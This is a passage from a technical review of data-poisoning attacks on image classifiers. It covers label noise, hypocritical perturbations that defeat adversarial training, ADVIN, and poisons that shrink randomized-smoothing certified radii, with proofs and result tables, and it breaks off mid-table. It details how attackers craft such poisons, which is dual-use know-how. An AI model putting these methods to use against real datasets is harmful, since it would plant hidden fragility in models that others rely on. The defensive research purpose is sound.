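Even so, 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set is 20,000 pictures. Someone selling a complete dataset could alter that many, but not someone slipping a few pictures into a collection gathered from the web. He et al. did not test the partly poisoned networks in noise. Running the four noise tests on the 40% and 60% mixtures would directly test whether the networks are still fragile in noise when their clean accuracy is nearly normal.

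### Further doubts

The reference networks on CIFAR-10 are weak. Their clean accuracies range from 78% to 89%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' curvature experiments. ResNet-50, the deepest of the three, did worst, which suggests that He and colleagues trained it too briefly or with unsuitable settings. Longer training may flatten the loss around the altered pictures, so the poison might have a different effect on a well-trained network.

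It is also odd that ResNet-50 was 78% accurate on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 73% on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. One possible reason is that the TinyImageNet networks began with parameters pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining on untampered pictures could have kept their clean accuracy normal. The preprint contains some evidence against this, since pretraining raised the poisoned VGG16's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3 points.

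Neither version of the paper states how strong the noise was. He and colleagues link to a code repository that may contain the settings, but without those settings nobody can match the results to a particular camera or to a severity level of a standard benchmark. They also seem to have used only one strength for each type of noise. The excess loss could be larger or smaller at other strengths, and a plot of accuracy against σ would show where the two networks' accuracies begin to differ.

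The results come without error bars or repeated runs. Each excess loss combines four accuracies rounded to the nearest point, so rounding alone could make it wrong by up to 2 points. Variation between training seeds matters more, but nobody has measured it for these networks, and the threshold of about 10 points comes from larger networks and other disturbances. The preprint is also slightly inconsistent. It gives the reference VGG16 a clean accuracy of 89% on CIFAR-10 in one table and 90% in another, although all three ρ̂ values are identical.

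He and colleagues didn't test the classifiers in fog, in rain or on compressed pictures, which is the largest gap in their experiments. They used JPEG compression only on the training pictures, as a possible remedy. The closest substitute for the missing tests is Rayleigh noise, but it changes each pixel separately, whereas fog lowers the contrast of whole regions. The noise tests can't replace the missing ones, because accuracy under one corruption doesn't clearly predict accuracy under another.

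No independent team seems to have published a replication. The 2026 version repeats the noise figures from the 2024 preprint, so they still come from the original experiment.

Other papers have examined how poisoning affects input curvature, though for different kinds of poison. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) propose using the Hessian with respect to the input to detect tampering, because poisoned data leave a recognisable pattern in its eigenvalues. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) studied clusters of wrongly labelled training examples in kernel ridge regression, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. He proved that such a cluster adds one large eigenvalue to the Hessian, and that this eigenvalue grows with the square of the attack's effectiveness. But he also found a class of poisons that stay effective while the curvature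 they add shrinks towards zero.

Normal curvature therefore doesn't prove that a model is untampered. Deferred poisoning should be easier to recognise from curvature, because the attacker is trying to produce high curvature, but this is a guess without measurements of the finished networks.

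## Wrong labels as a source of hidden vulnerability

Deferred poisoning alters the pictures but keeps every label correct. Training on unaltered pictures with some wrong labels can also cause hidden fragility, though nearly all the evidence for this concerns deliberately chosen perturbations.

A large neural network can usually fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. If one picture of a cat is labelled "dog", nothing in the rest of the data explains that label, so the network has to memorise the picture as an exception. If it extends the exception only to very similar pictures, few new pictures are affected and clean accuracy stays high. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. But an attacker who starts from a picture of a similar cat now needs only a small change to get the label "dog".

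Overfitting to wrong labels isn't always benign. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a general decline in accuracy on new data when networks memorise wrong labels. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports the same decline after long training. The vulnerability stays hidden only while the wrong labels are too few, or too well isolated, to lower clean accuracy noticeably.

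### How few wrong labels are enough

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved that under certain conditions a small share of wrong labels makes every perfectly fitting classifier vulnerable. They assume that much of the data falls into a limited number of clusters. Let ζ be a finite set of cluster centres, |ζ| their number, and B(s) the ball of radius ρ around the centre s. The theorem has three conditions:

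- a new picture falls into at least one of the balls with probability at least c₁;
- it falls into any particular ball with probability at least c₂/|ζ|;
- each ball contains pictures of only one class.

Now draw m training pictures at random and flip each label with probability η. If

m ≥ (|ζ| / (η c₂)) · ln(|ζ|/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at a budget of 2ρ. Adversarial error is 100% minus robust accuracy under the best possible attack. The budget uses the same measure of distance as the balls.

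A given training picture lands in a particular ball and receives a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/|ζ|. The probability that none of the m pictures does so is at most exp(−ηc₂m/|ζ|), which the condition on m makes no larger than δ/|ζ|. Summed over all the balls, the probability that at least one ball lacks a wrong label is at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, every ball contains a training picture whose wrong label the classifier has memorised. Two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker who can move a picture that far can move any picture in the ball onto the memorised one.

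Suppose the data consist of 100 equally likely clusters, so that c₁ = c₂ = 1. With 1% wrong labels and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives m = 10,000 · ln(10,000), or about 92,000 training pictures. About 920 of them have wrong labels, roughly nine per cluster. Every classifier that fits such a dataset perfectly can be fooled on practically every new picture by a change of at most two cluster radii. With only 20,000 pictures, there are two wrong labels per cluster on average, and about 86% of the clusters contain at least one, so most new pictures are still vulnerable.

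Wrong labels need not lower clean accuracy. A classifier could be correct everywhere except at the exact positions of the 920 mislabelled pictures. New pictures would almost never coincide with those, so validation would show no errors, while robust accuracy at a budget of 2ρ would be close to zero.

### Experiments with handwritten digits

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem they call toy-MNIST. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made 4,000 training examples by adding fresh Gaussian noise to one or the other. They then flipped a share of the labels, trained a small network, and subjected it to a strong attack, 400 steps of PGD with a budget of 64/255.

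When the added noise was weak, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network couldn't memorise the wrong labels. Its training error stayed high, and its test and adversarial errors stayed low. With stronger noise, the network could tell the examples apart and fit every label. At the strongest setting, test error remained near zero over a range of label-noise rates while adversarial error rose considerably.

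They also looked at how the network represented the pictures internally. Most successful attacks moved a picture close to mislabelled training examples of the same digit, as the proof would suggest. An attacked 0, for example, ended up near training 0s labelled 1.

Researchers gave random labels to varying shares of the full MNIST training set and trained convolutional networks. Adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. Networks trained without added label noise were the baseline, so the experiment demonstrates a vulnerability to adversarial perturbations that ordinary test error largely fails to reveal.

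There is some evidence that wrong labels also make classifiers of colour photographs vulnerable to mild attacks. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives rough values, read from a plot of the earlier results, for a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10. With 10% label noise, adversarial error reached 80% at a perturbation budget of about 0.004, or 1/255. With 70% label noise, a quarter of that budget was enough, although a network trained on so many wrong labels would probably fail validation.

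Adversarial training makes wrong labels harder to memorise, because the network has to give the same answer for all pictures close to each training picture. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. An ordinary network fitted all the labels, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, of which 994 had randomised labels. However, the adversarially trained network still memorised most of the wrong labels. If they used all 60,000 training pictures, 9,000 received random labels and about 8,100 of those labels were wrong, so the network failed to fit only about one in eight of the wrong labels.

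Adversarial training can also keep a network from fitting correct labels. An unusual cat is hard for the training algorithm to distinguish from a labelling mistake, and Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks misfit such rare pictures as well. They think this partly explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. For a ResNet-50, clean accuracy fell from 95% to 93% with a weak training attack and to 82% with a stronger one.

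Sanyal and colleagues describe inserted label noise as a new security threat because an attacker could use it to make models vulnerable without reducing test accuracy. But removing the wrong labels would not make a network robust. They argue that ordinary training also favours simple decision boundaries that pass too close to the data, even when every label is correct.

### Why networks suffer more than the theorem requires

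Paleka and Sanyal object that the theorem's conditions are very strong, because it is unclear why MNIST or CIFAR-10 would fall into dense balls that each contain a single class. They prove a version for any bounded region C of possible pictures. Let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover C, and μ the probability that a picture falls in C. If there are at least (8N/(μη)) · ln(2N/δ) training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits them perfectly has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 at budget ρ.

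This result doesn't require pure clusters, but N can be enormous. For MNIST and a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theory requires at least 10⁷⁸⁴ training pictures, whereas the experiments showed the effect with about 50,000. Assuming that the pictures really vary in only a few dimensions doesn't remove the mismatch, because the theory would match the CIFAR-10 results only if the pictures varied in fewer than two.

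No proof can close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a counterexample in which the data are spread evenly over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. The points are so far apart that a classifier can memorise every wrong label and remain robust almost everywhere, even with 1.01ⁿ training examples in n dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images (n = 3,072), that is about 19 trillion examples.

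So the amount of label noise can't explain the damage alone. The damage also depends on the model's inductive bias, meaning which functions training tends to produce out of the many that fit the data. A network that fits a wrong label may also misclassify pictures other than the mislabelled one.

Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with data on a horizontal line and an attacker who can also move points slightly above it. One kind of classifier memorises a wrong label by cutting out a tiny interval around it, so only points very near that interval are vulnerable. Another kind can memorise the label only with a T-shaped region, whose thin stem touches the line at the mislabelled point and whose wide bar lies just above the line. Every correctly labelled point under the bar is then vulnerable to a small upward push. With this second kind, a training set just large enough to contain about one wrong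 label can make a fixed share of the data vulnerable, however short the distance the attacker can move points.

The paper offers the T-shape as an illustration, not as an established account of real networks. It also conjectures, but does not prove, that even networks with one hidden layer need only a moderate number of examples to become vulnerable.

### Random, human and chosen errors

Most of these results assume that every picture is equally likely to be mislabelled, but human errors are less evenly spread. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with human labels, of which about 9% and 40% respectively were wrong, and compared them with networks trained on uniformly random errors at the same rates. The random errors reduced robustness more on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained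 on clean labels.

Their explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few neighbours. Suppose half of all pictures belong to 10 common groups and the other half to 10,000 rare ones. A memorised error in a common group can endanger up to 5% of all pictures, but one in a rare group can endanger at most 0.005%. In support of this, the pictures that annotators mislabelled in CIFAR-10 had above-average memorisation scores, meaning the network could not easily predict their labels from the other pictures.

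The human labels for CIFAR-10 were majority votes among three annotators. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) lists error rates of 17.2% for one set of single-annotator labels and 40.2% for the worst available set. Cheaper labelling could therefore be more harmful than the majority-vote result suggests.

Unlike people who mislabel pictures by accident, an attacker would choose typical pictures in crowded regions. In the example with 100 clusters, the attacker would need only one well-placed wrong label per cluster, or 100 in total. With random errors, it would take about 920, because many land in clusters that already have one.

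Paleka and Sanyal proved that this advantage is limited. They compared uniform random flips with an attacker who can insert any mislabelled examples. The random flips cause at least half as much adversarial error as the chosen labels if they get a training set larger by roughly a logarithmic factor and the evasion attack gets twice the budget. These allowances matter in practice. A doubled budget means 2/255 instead of 1/255, and an attacker who needs a ninth as many wrong labels is much harder to catch, although a reviewer can easily spot a typical cat labelled "dog".

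The comparison counts only pictures within the perturbation budget of a mislabeled one. It leaves out the inductive bias that seems to cause most of the vulnerability in real networks. The CIFAR experiments tested human and random labeling errors but not errors chosen by an attacker, so it is uncertain how much an attacker would gain by choosing labels carefully.

### Would random noise find the memorised labels?

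A memorised picture may sit in a pocket of wrong answers too small for random noise to hit. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives the wrong answer within a distance of 1.4 from a memorised picture, and a test picture lies 1.5 away from it. The test picture's margin is then at most 0.10, which an attack at 1/255 can easily cross in a suitable direction. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 moves the test picture by about 2.8, almost entirely at right angles to the line between the two pictures, so the noisy copy is more than 3 away from the memorised picture. The flat-boundary formula would predict an error of 2.3%, but the noisy copy would practically never land in the pocket.

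Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied an even more extreme case, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. They fitted a smooth curve to 80 noisy data points and then changed its value only at those points, bringing it within 0.3 of each observed value. Without an attack, both versions had a median loss of 0.072. When an attacker could shift the input by 0.05, on a scale from −2 to 2, the loss rose to 0.158 for the smooth curve and 0.489 for the altered one. Random noise would not reveal this difference, because it has zero probability of moving an input exactly onto one of the 80 altered points.

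Peng and Yang also proved that more data can make a model that closely fits its training data less robust, since each noisy data point adds another spike that an attacker can reach. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem implies the same, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels.

Real networks may not memorise in isolated pockets, however. If the memorised region is shaped like Paleka and Sanyal's T, noise can easily push inputs into it. For a point on the line under the middle of a wide bar, about 16% of noisy copies rise far enough to reach the bar when σ equals the bar's height above the line. Linear classifiers can't form pockets at all. They can only memorise wrong labels by giving weight to irrelevant features, which affects every input. A weight of 1 on one relevant feature and 0.1 on each of 299 irrelevant ones makes the weight vector twice as long as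 the relevant weight alone would. If the irrelevant features average zero, this halves the typical margin and makes the classifier more sensitive to random noise too.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found a related effect for changes in the data that no attacker chose. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite pictures where geographic region was a misleading clue to the label, and made half the labels noisy. Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on data without the misleading clue. Without label noise, the two accuracies rose together. The same pattern appeared in a test with coloured digits at high noise rates.

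These changes are quite different from sensor noise or compression. The theorem in that paper requires the average change to push the model's score towards the wrong class, whereas Gaussian noise averages to zero. Fog might meet this condition because it shifts whole regions of a picture in a similar way, but the experiments did not include it.

Few studies have directly measured how networks that memorised wrong labels perform under natural corruption, and none seems to have done so on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) covers both subjects, but it uses corrupted pictures only to produce realistic labelling errors, not to measure accuracy under corruption. In the Toy-MNIST experiment, the network classified nearly all test pictures correctly at some label-noise rates, even though the pictures contained random noise.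 At the strongest setting, the noise had about four times the vector length of the largest permitted attack. But the network had trained on the same kind of noise, so this is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar disturbances.

### Stopping before the network memorises

Networks usually learn the general pattern first and the exceptions later. In toy-MNIST, the network separated the correctly labelled digits well after 20 iterations but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. Attacks succeeded far less often at that point than after 160 iterations, when the network had fitted every wrong label. Ending training before the model fits everything, known as early stopping, can therefore prevent part of the vulnerability. Some satellite networks did not fully fit the noisy labels, because of early stopping or other limits. Among these networks, accuracy on familiar and changed data again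 rose together, though less closely than with clean labels.

It is hard to know when to stop training, because validation accuracy hardly falls as the network memorises wrong labels if the overfitting is benign. Accuracy on attacked validation pictures, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to decide when to stop, would be a better guide to this kind of damage. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested stopping at the peak of a complexity measure. This worked with few wrong labels but failed with many, where using accuracy on noisy validation labels worked better.

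Another option is to penalise memorisation during training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a penalty for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. The penalty made the model fit the wrong labels less, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures stayed high and its test accuracy improved. The experiment did not measure robustness to attacks.

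Early stopping works only if wrong labels take longer to learn than correct ones. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* reports that when a wrong label is plausible for a blurred or otherwise degraded picture, the network fits it as easily as a correct one. An attacker could exploit this by mislabelling ambiguous pictures. But if those pictures are also unusual, Paleka and Sanyal's results suggest that each wrong label would make fewer other pictures vulnerable.

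## Poisoning that defeats robust training and certification

Adversarial training makes wrong labels harder to memorise, and it also protects against many poisons that don't change the labels. Tao and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures altered with one of four older poisons. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 9% to 23%, while adversarial training gave 77% to 84%. The adversarially trained networks' robust accuracy was at most about 2 points below the reference model's.

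Those poisons mostly target ordinary training. An attacker who expects adversarial training can choose alterations that remain effective despite it, as the stability attack aims to do. The experiments on this attack test deliberately chosen perturbations, not random noise.

### Strengthening weak but useful features

Tao and colleagues explain the attack with a simple model of the data. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

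x₁ ~ N(y, σ²), and x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, σ²).

Here N(m, σ²) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance σ², and η is much smaller than 1. A single weak feature predicts the class only slightly better than chance, but thousands of them together predict it very well. In a photograph, the strong feature might be an animal's outline, and the weak features might be faint patterns spread over many pixels.

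The fragile linear classifier uses every feature, with weights (1, η, …, η), and no other classifier is more accurate on undisturbed data. The robust linear classifier uses only the strong feature, x₁. An attacker who can change each feature by ε = 2η can move the average of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so they all indicate the wrong class. The same attack reduces the strong feature's average only from 1 to 1 − 2η.

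In this model, adversarially training a linear classifier is like ordinary training on data whose feature averages have all moved towards zero by the budget used in training, called the defence budget. Averages that reach zero stay there. On clean data, a defence budget of 2η removes the weak features and leaves the robust classifier.

The poisoner shifts every feature of the training data by ε towards the correct class, so the averages become 1 + ε and η + ε. Adversarial training with a defence budget of ε then subtracts ε, which returns the averages to 1 and η. The victim therefore ends up with the same fragile classifier that ordinary training on clean data would produce. Tao and colleagues call this shift a hypocritical perturbation because it makes the weak features seem more reliable than they are.

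In this model, poison does harm when it makes the training data easier to classify, but not when it shifts the features towards the wrong class. With ε = 2η, shifting them towards the wrong class changes the weak features' averages to −η, which is still within the defence budget, so the adversarially trained classifier does not use them.

### A numerical example

Suppose η = 0.01, ε = 0.02, d = 30,000 and σ = 1/3. The poison shifts each feature by only 6% of its standard deviation, so no single feature would look unusual.

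On clean data, the fragile classifier's score for the correct class averages 1 + 30,000 × 0.01² = 4. Its standard deviation is σ times the length of the weight vector, or (1/3) × 2 = 0.67. The accuracy is therefore Φ(4/0.67) = Φ(6), or almost exactly 100%. An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights, which is 0.02 × 301 = 6.02. The average score then falls to −2.02 and the accuracy to Φ(−3.03), or about 0.1%.

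The robust classifier's accuracy is Φ(3) on clean data and Φ(2.94) under attack. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1/3 to every feature, instead of an attack, doubles the variance of both scores, so the accuracies become Φ(4.24) for the fragile classifier and Φ(2.12) for the robust one.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Random noise | Attack with ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile classifier | almost 100 | almost 100 | 0.1 |
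| Robust classifier | 99.9 | 98.3 | 99.8 |

A developer who chose between the two classifiers by either clean accuracy or accuracy under noise would pick the fragile one. The random changes from noise largely cancel, as they do in any linear score with many inputs.

Which classifier has the larger margin also depends on how distance is measured. In Euclidean length, a typical input lies 2 units from the fragile classifier's boundary and 1 unit from the robust classifier's. Measured by the largest change to any one feature, the distances are about 0.013 and 1. An attacker limited by Euclidean length would therefore do worse against the fragile classifier than against the robust one, whatever the limit. Real networks have curved boundaries and may behave differently, but the example proves that a classifier can perform well in random noise and still have almost no resistance to small changes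 to each feature.

Testing robust accuracy doesn't reveal the classifier's fragility either if the test data contain the same poison. On poisoned inputs, an attack with ε = 0.02 only cancels the poison and returns the fragile classifier's average score to 4. A developer who validated on part of the tampered dataset would measure a robust accuracy of almost 100%, when the true figure is 0.1%.

### How large the defence budget has to be

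In the Gaussian model, a defence budget of ε + η is exactly enough, because it reduces the weak features' averages to zero. Tao and colleagues proved that with any smaller budget the classifier still relies on all the weak features. This reliance shrinks as the budget grows. In the example, ε + η is 0.03. Defence budgets of 0.025, 0.027 and 0.029 give robust accuracies of about 12%, 58% and 98%, so falling slightly short does little harm.

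For other data, Tao and colleagues proved that a defence budget of 2ε is sufficient against any poison with a budget of ε. Let x be an original training picture and x + p its poisoned version. Every picture within ε of x is also within 2ε of x + p, so

max L(f(x + p + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ 2ε is at least max L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The left side is the loss that the victim's training reduces, and the right side is the loss under attack on the original picture. If training makes the left side small, the right side must be small too. The same argument works when the poison and evasion budgets differ, provided the defence budget equals their sum.

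The inequality doesn't guarantee that training can make the left side small. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) show how hard this is in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with various defence budgets and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Defence budget, clean training data | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
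| Clean accuracy (%) | 92.6 | 90.2 | 85.1 | 67.9 | 34.5 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 29.3 | 41.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 29.4 |

Increasing the defence budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 17 points and raised robust accuracy by less than 1 point. A developer who always used the larger budget as a precaution would lose that clean accuracy even when nobody had tampered with the data.

### The stability attack on photographs

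The attacker needs a network to find the weak features in the pictures, because they aren't labeled. Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for this purpose, using brief adversarial training with a budget of only 2/255. They then altered every training picture by up to 8/255, using 100 steps of PGD to lower this network's loss on the correct label. Because its training budget was small, the network relies on features that survive slight perturbations but not an attack at 8/255.

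The victims used adversarial training with a defence budget of 8/255. The table gives the reference model's accuracy first, then the poisoned model's. Tao and colleagues measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a set of several attacks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Accuracy (%), reference / poisoned | Clean | Robust | Excess loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2 / 88.1 | 47.0 / 35.4 | 17 |
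| SVHN | 94.0 / 96.1 | 50.5 / 35.4 | 17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2 / 62.2 | 24.3 / 18.7 | 12 |
| TinyImageNet | 49.3 / 55.9 | 18.5 / 12.5 | 13 |

On all four datasets, poisoning raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as the Gaussian model predicts. This is stronger evidence of hidden fragility than most of the deferred poisoning results, because a developer checking clean accuracy would have no reason to suspect tampering and might even prefer the poisoned dataset. The figures are averages over three runs, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 1 point in every case, so differences between seeds can't explain the gap. Part of the excess loss comes from the gain in clean accuracy, which accounts for about 6 of the 17 points on CIFAR-10.

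The poisoned CIFAR-10 network performs similarly to one trained on clean data with too small a defence budget. Its accuracy was 88.1% on clean images and 37.6% under 20-step PGD. The network that Wang and colleagues trained on clean data with a budget of 4/255 had accuracies of 90.2% and 41.1%. The two groups used slightly different training settings, but the similarity fits the theory, in which the poison cancels part of the defence. These two accuracies alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether a model's weakness comes from tampered data or from a developer's choice of settings.

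The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's network architecture. Poisoned images prepared with a ResNet-18 also lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by 12 to 14 points on five other architectures. Clean accuracy rose on all five, including by 10 points on VGG16.

The attacker needs to control most of the data. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 pictures were poisoned, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 50.6%, the same as for a fully clean dataset. It fell to 49.2% with 40% poisoned, 47.0% with 60% and 43.7% with 80%. Deferred poisoning had a clear effect when He and colleagues poisoned 40% of the pictures, but they tested it on ordinarily trained networks and used different measures.

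The disguise also works only if the victim uses adversarial training. With ordinary training, the same poisoned pictures lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 94.2% to 75.9%. A buyer who first trained a network on the dataset in the ordinary way and tested it on clean pictures would probably notice the drop.

Raising the defence budget repaired most of the damage. Tao and colleagues tried budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 and found that 14/255 worked best for standard adversarial training.

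| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, defence budget 8/255 | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Poisoned data, 8/255 | 88.1 | 35.4 |
| Poisoned data, 8/255, with blurred training pictures | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Poisoned data, 14/255 | 80.0 | 48.6 |

With the larger budget, the network trained on poisoned data was as robust as the reference model and only 2 points less accurate on clean pictures. Two variants of adversarial training gave similar results. Adding random noise to the training pictures while keeping the budget at 8/255 raised robust accuracy by less than 1 point.

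These results are encouraging, but a real victim wouldn't know whether the data was poisoned or how strong the poison was. Finding the best budget takes many compute-intensive training runs and clean pictures for measuring robust accuracy. If the validation pictures were poisoned, the victim could easily choose a budget that is too small.

Robust error-minimising noise, which was designed to lower the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks, reduces robust accuracy almost as much as an improved version of the hypocritical perturbation. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 33.1% with the noise and 32.8% with the perturbation. The noise took over 22 hours to prepare, compared with 36 minutes for the perturbation. The original study of the noise did not measure robust accuracy, so it missed this effect.

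### A stronger poison that is easier to notice

Wang and colleagues proposed ADVIN (adversarially inducing noise), which adds features of a wrong class, whereas a hypocritical perturbation strengthens features of the correct one. The attacker arranges the classes in a circle and gives every picture features of the next class. If "bird" comes before "cat", all the birds receive cat-like features but keep the label "bird". The victim's network then learns that cat-like features mean "bird" and misclassifies untampered pictures of cats.

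The attack needs this consistency. When Wang and colleagues instead picked a random wrong class for each picture, adversarial training still worked well. The added features must also be robust, because adversarial training discards features that aren't. To make them, the attacker adversarially trains a network on the altered pictures with the shifted labels, updates the alterations to suit that network, and repeats both steps until the network assigns 99% of the pictures to the intended wrong class.

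On CIFAR-10, ADVIN cut the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 51.7% to 0.57% under 20-step PGD. The network's clean accuracy also fell, from 85.1% to 56.5%, and an ordinarily trained network's clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 13.1%. Testing on clean validation images would therefore reveal the problem at once, but testing on poisoned ones would not, since the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on its poisoned training images was over 95%.

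Wang and colleagues also used much larger poison, allowing changes of up to 32/255, which is four times the budget of the evasion attack and an eighth of the whole brightness range. At this size, the older error-minimising noise reduced robust accuracy to 13.3%, so the large budget probably explains part of ADVIN's success. A guaranteed defence would need a budget of 32/255 + 8/255 = 40/255, which is useless in practice because a defence budget of 32/255 already reduced clean accuracy to 34.5%, even with clean data.

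ADVIN does come close to hidden fragility in two less prominent results. Raising the defence budget to 16/255 restored the poisoned network's clean accuracy almost fully, to 67.4% against 67.9% for the reference model, but restored its robust accuracy only partly, to 44.3% against 52.5%.

The other case arose when only 80% of the training pictures were poisoned. Clean accuracy was 80.6%, less than 5 points below normal, while robust accuracy was 37.9%, almost 14 points below. A network trained on only the clean fifth had a robust accuracy of 35.2%. The poisoned pictures helped the network classify undisturbed pictures but added only 2.7 points of robust accuracy, so the victim would have a less robust network than the size of the dataset suggests.

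Adversarial training can also fail on a single chosen picture while working normally on the rest. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, altered 4% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures by up to 16/255 to make the victim's model misclassify one test picture. The victim used a small defence budget of 2/255. The attack succeeded in 62.5% of trials when the victim trained a ResNet-18, the design the attacker had used to prepare the poison. On the undisturbed target, it never succeeded when the victim trained a VGG11, and an older method aimed at ordinary training never succeeded with either network.

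Clean and robust accuracy on the test set changed in almost the same way during training with and without this poison, so neither measure would have revealed it. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on one poisoned dataset for 40, 60 and 80 passes through the data, the attack succeeded in 0%, 62.5% and 100% of the runs, respectively. In the longer runs, robust accuracy on the test set had passed its peak and begun to decline, so stopping near the peak might protect the victim. However, this attack doesn't make networks fragile in general, and these results don't show how poisoned networks behave under noise.

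### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing provides a robustness guarantee. It uses an existing classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify a picture x, the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common class.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The result of the vote is then the same for every picture whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

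r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This distance is the certified radius. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

That is the flat-boundary formula solved for the distance. For the vote, it is a guarantee rather than an estimate, because of all the regions that could contain 99% of the noisy copies, the one with a flat boundary loses them fastest as the picture moves.

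The certified radius is therefore accuracy under random noise converted into a distance. With two classes and σ = 0.25, a base classifier that is correct on 99% of the noisy copies gives a radius of 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. If poisoning lowers that to 95%, the radius shrinks to 0.25 × 1.64 = 0.41, and at 80% it is 0.21. A smaller certified radius for correctly classified pictures is thus direct evidence of greater sensitivity to random noise. But a σ of 0.25 is strong noise, about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, so the radius doesn't show how the base classifier performs under slight noise.

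The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is right, so testers count the radius as zero when the vote is wrong. It also covers only perturbations of limited Euclidean length. In the numerical example above, the fragile classifier would have a certified radius of about 2 for a typical input, twice that of the robust classifier. The certificate would be correct, because the attack that defeats the fragile classifier has a length of more than 2, but it would mislead a developer worried about attacks that change each feature very slightly.

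### Shrinking the certified radius

An ordinary network performs poorly on pictures with this much noise, and its certified radius is close to zero. Developers who want certificates therefore train the base classifier specifically for certification. The simplest method, Gaussian augmentation, trains it on noisy pictures. MACER adds a term to the loss that directly increases the certified radius, and SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the vote over noisy copies.

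These methods protect against poisons aimed at ordinary training. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) describes a poison that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10's ships from 92.7% to 0.4%. With Gaussian augmentation, the same poison reduced accuracy on ships from 88.8% to 88.4%.

They then designed a poison for victims who use randomized smoothing. The attacker picks a target class and alters its training pictures, which keep their correct labels. The alterations u solve a two-level problem:

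minimise the average certified radius of θ*(u) on the target class,

where θ*(u) are the parameters that the victim's training produces from the altered and unaltered pictures together. The attacker trains a network for a few steps, estimates how changing the pictures would change its parameters and therefore the radius, adjusts the pictures, and repeats. Counting votes gives no usable gradient, so the attacker works with the average class probabilities over the noisy copies instead. Restarting the network from time to time keeps the poison from suiting only one set of starting parameters.

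Mehra and colleagues altered all the ships in the CIFAR-10 training data by up to 0.03, or just under 8/255, and all the 8s in MNIST by up to 0.1. They trained five victim networks for each setting and certified 500 clean test pictures of the target class, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. In the table, the reference model comes first, and clean accuracy is the accuracy of the vote on undisturbed pictures of the target class.

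| Target class and training method, reference / poisoned | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
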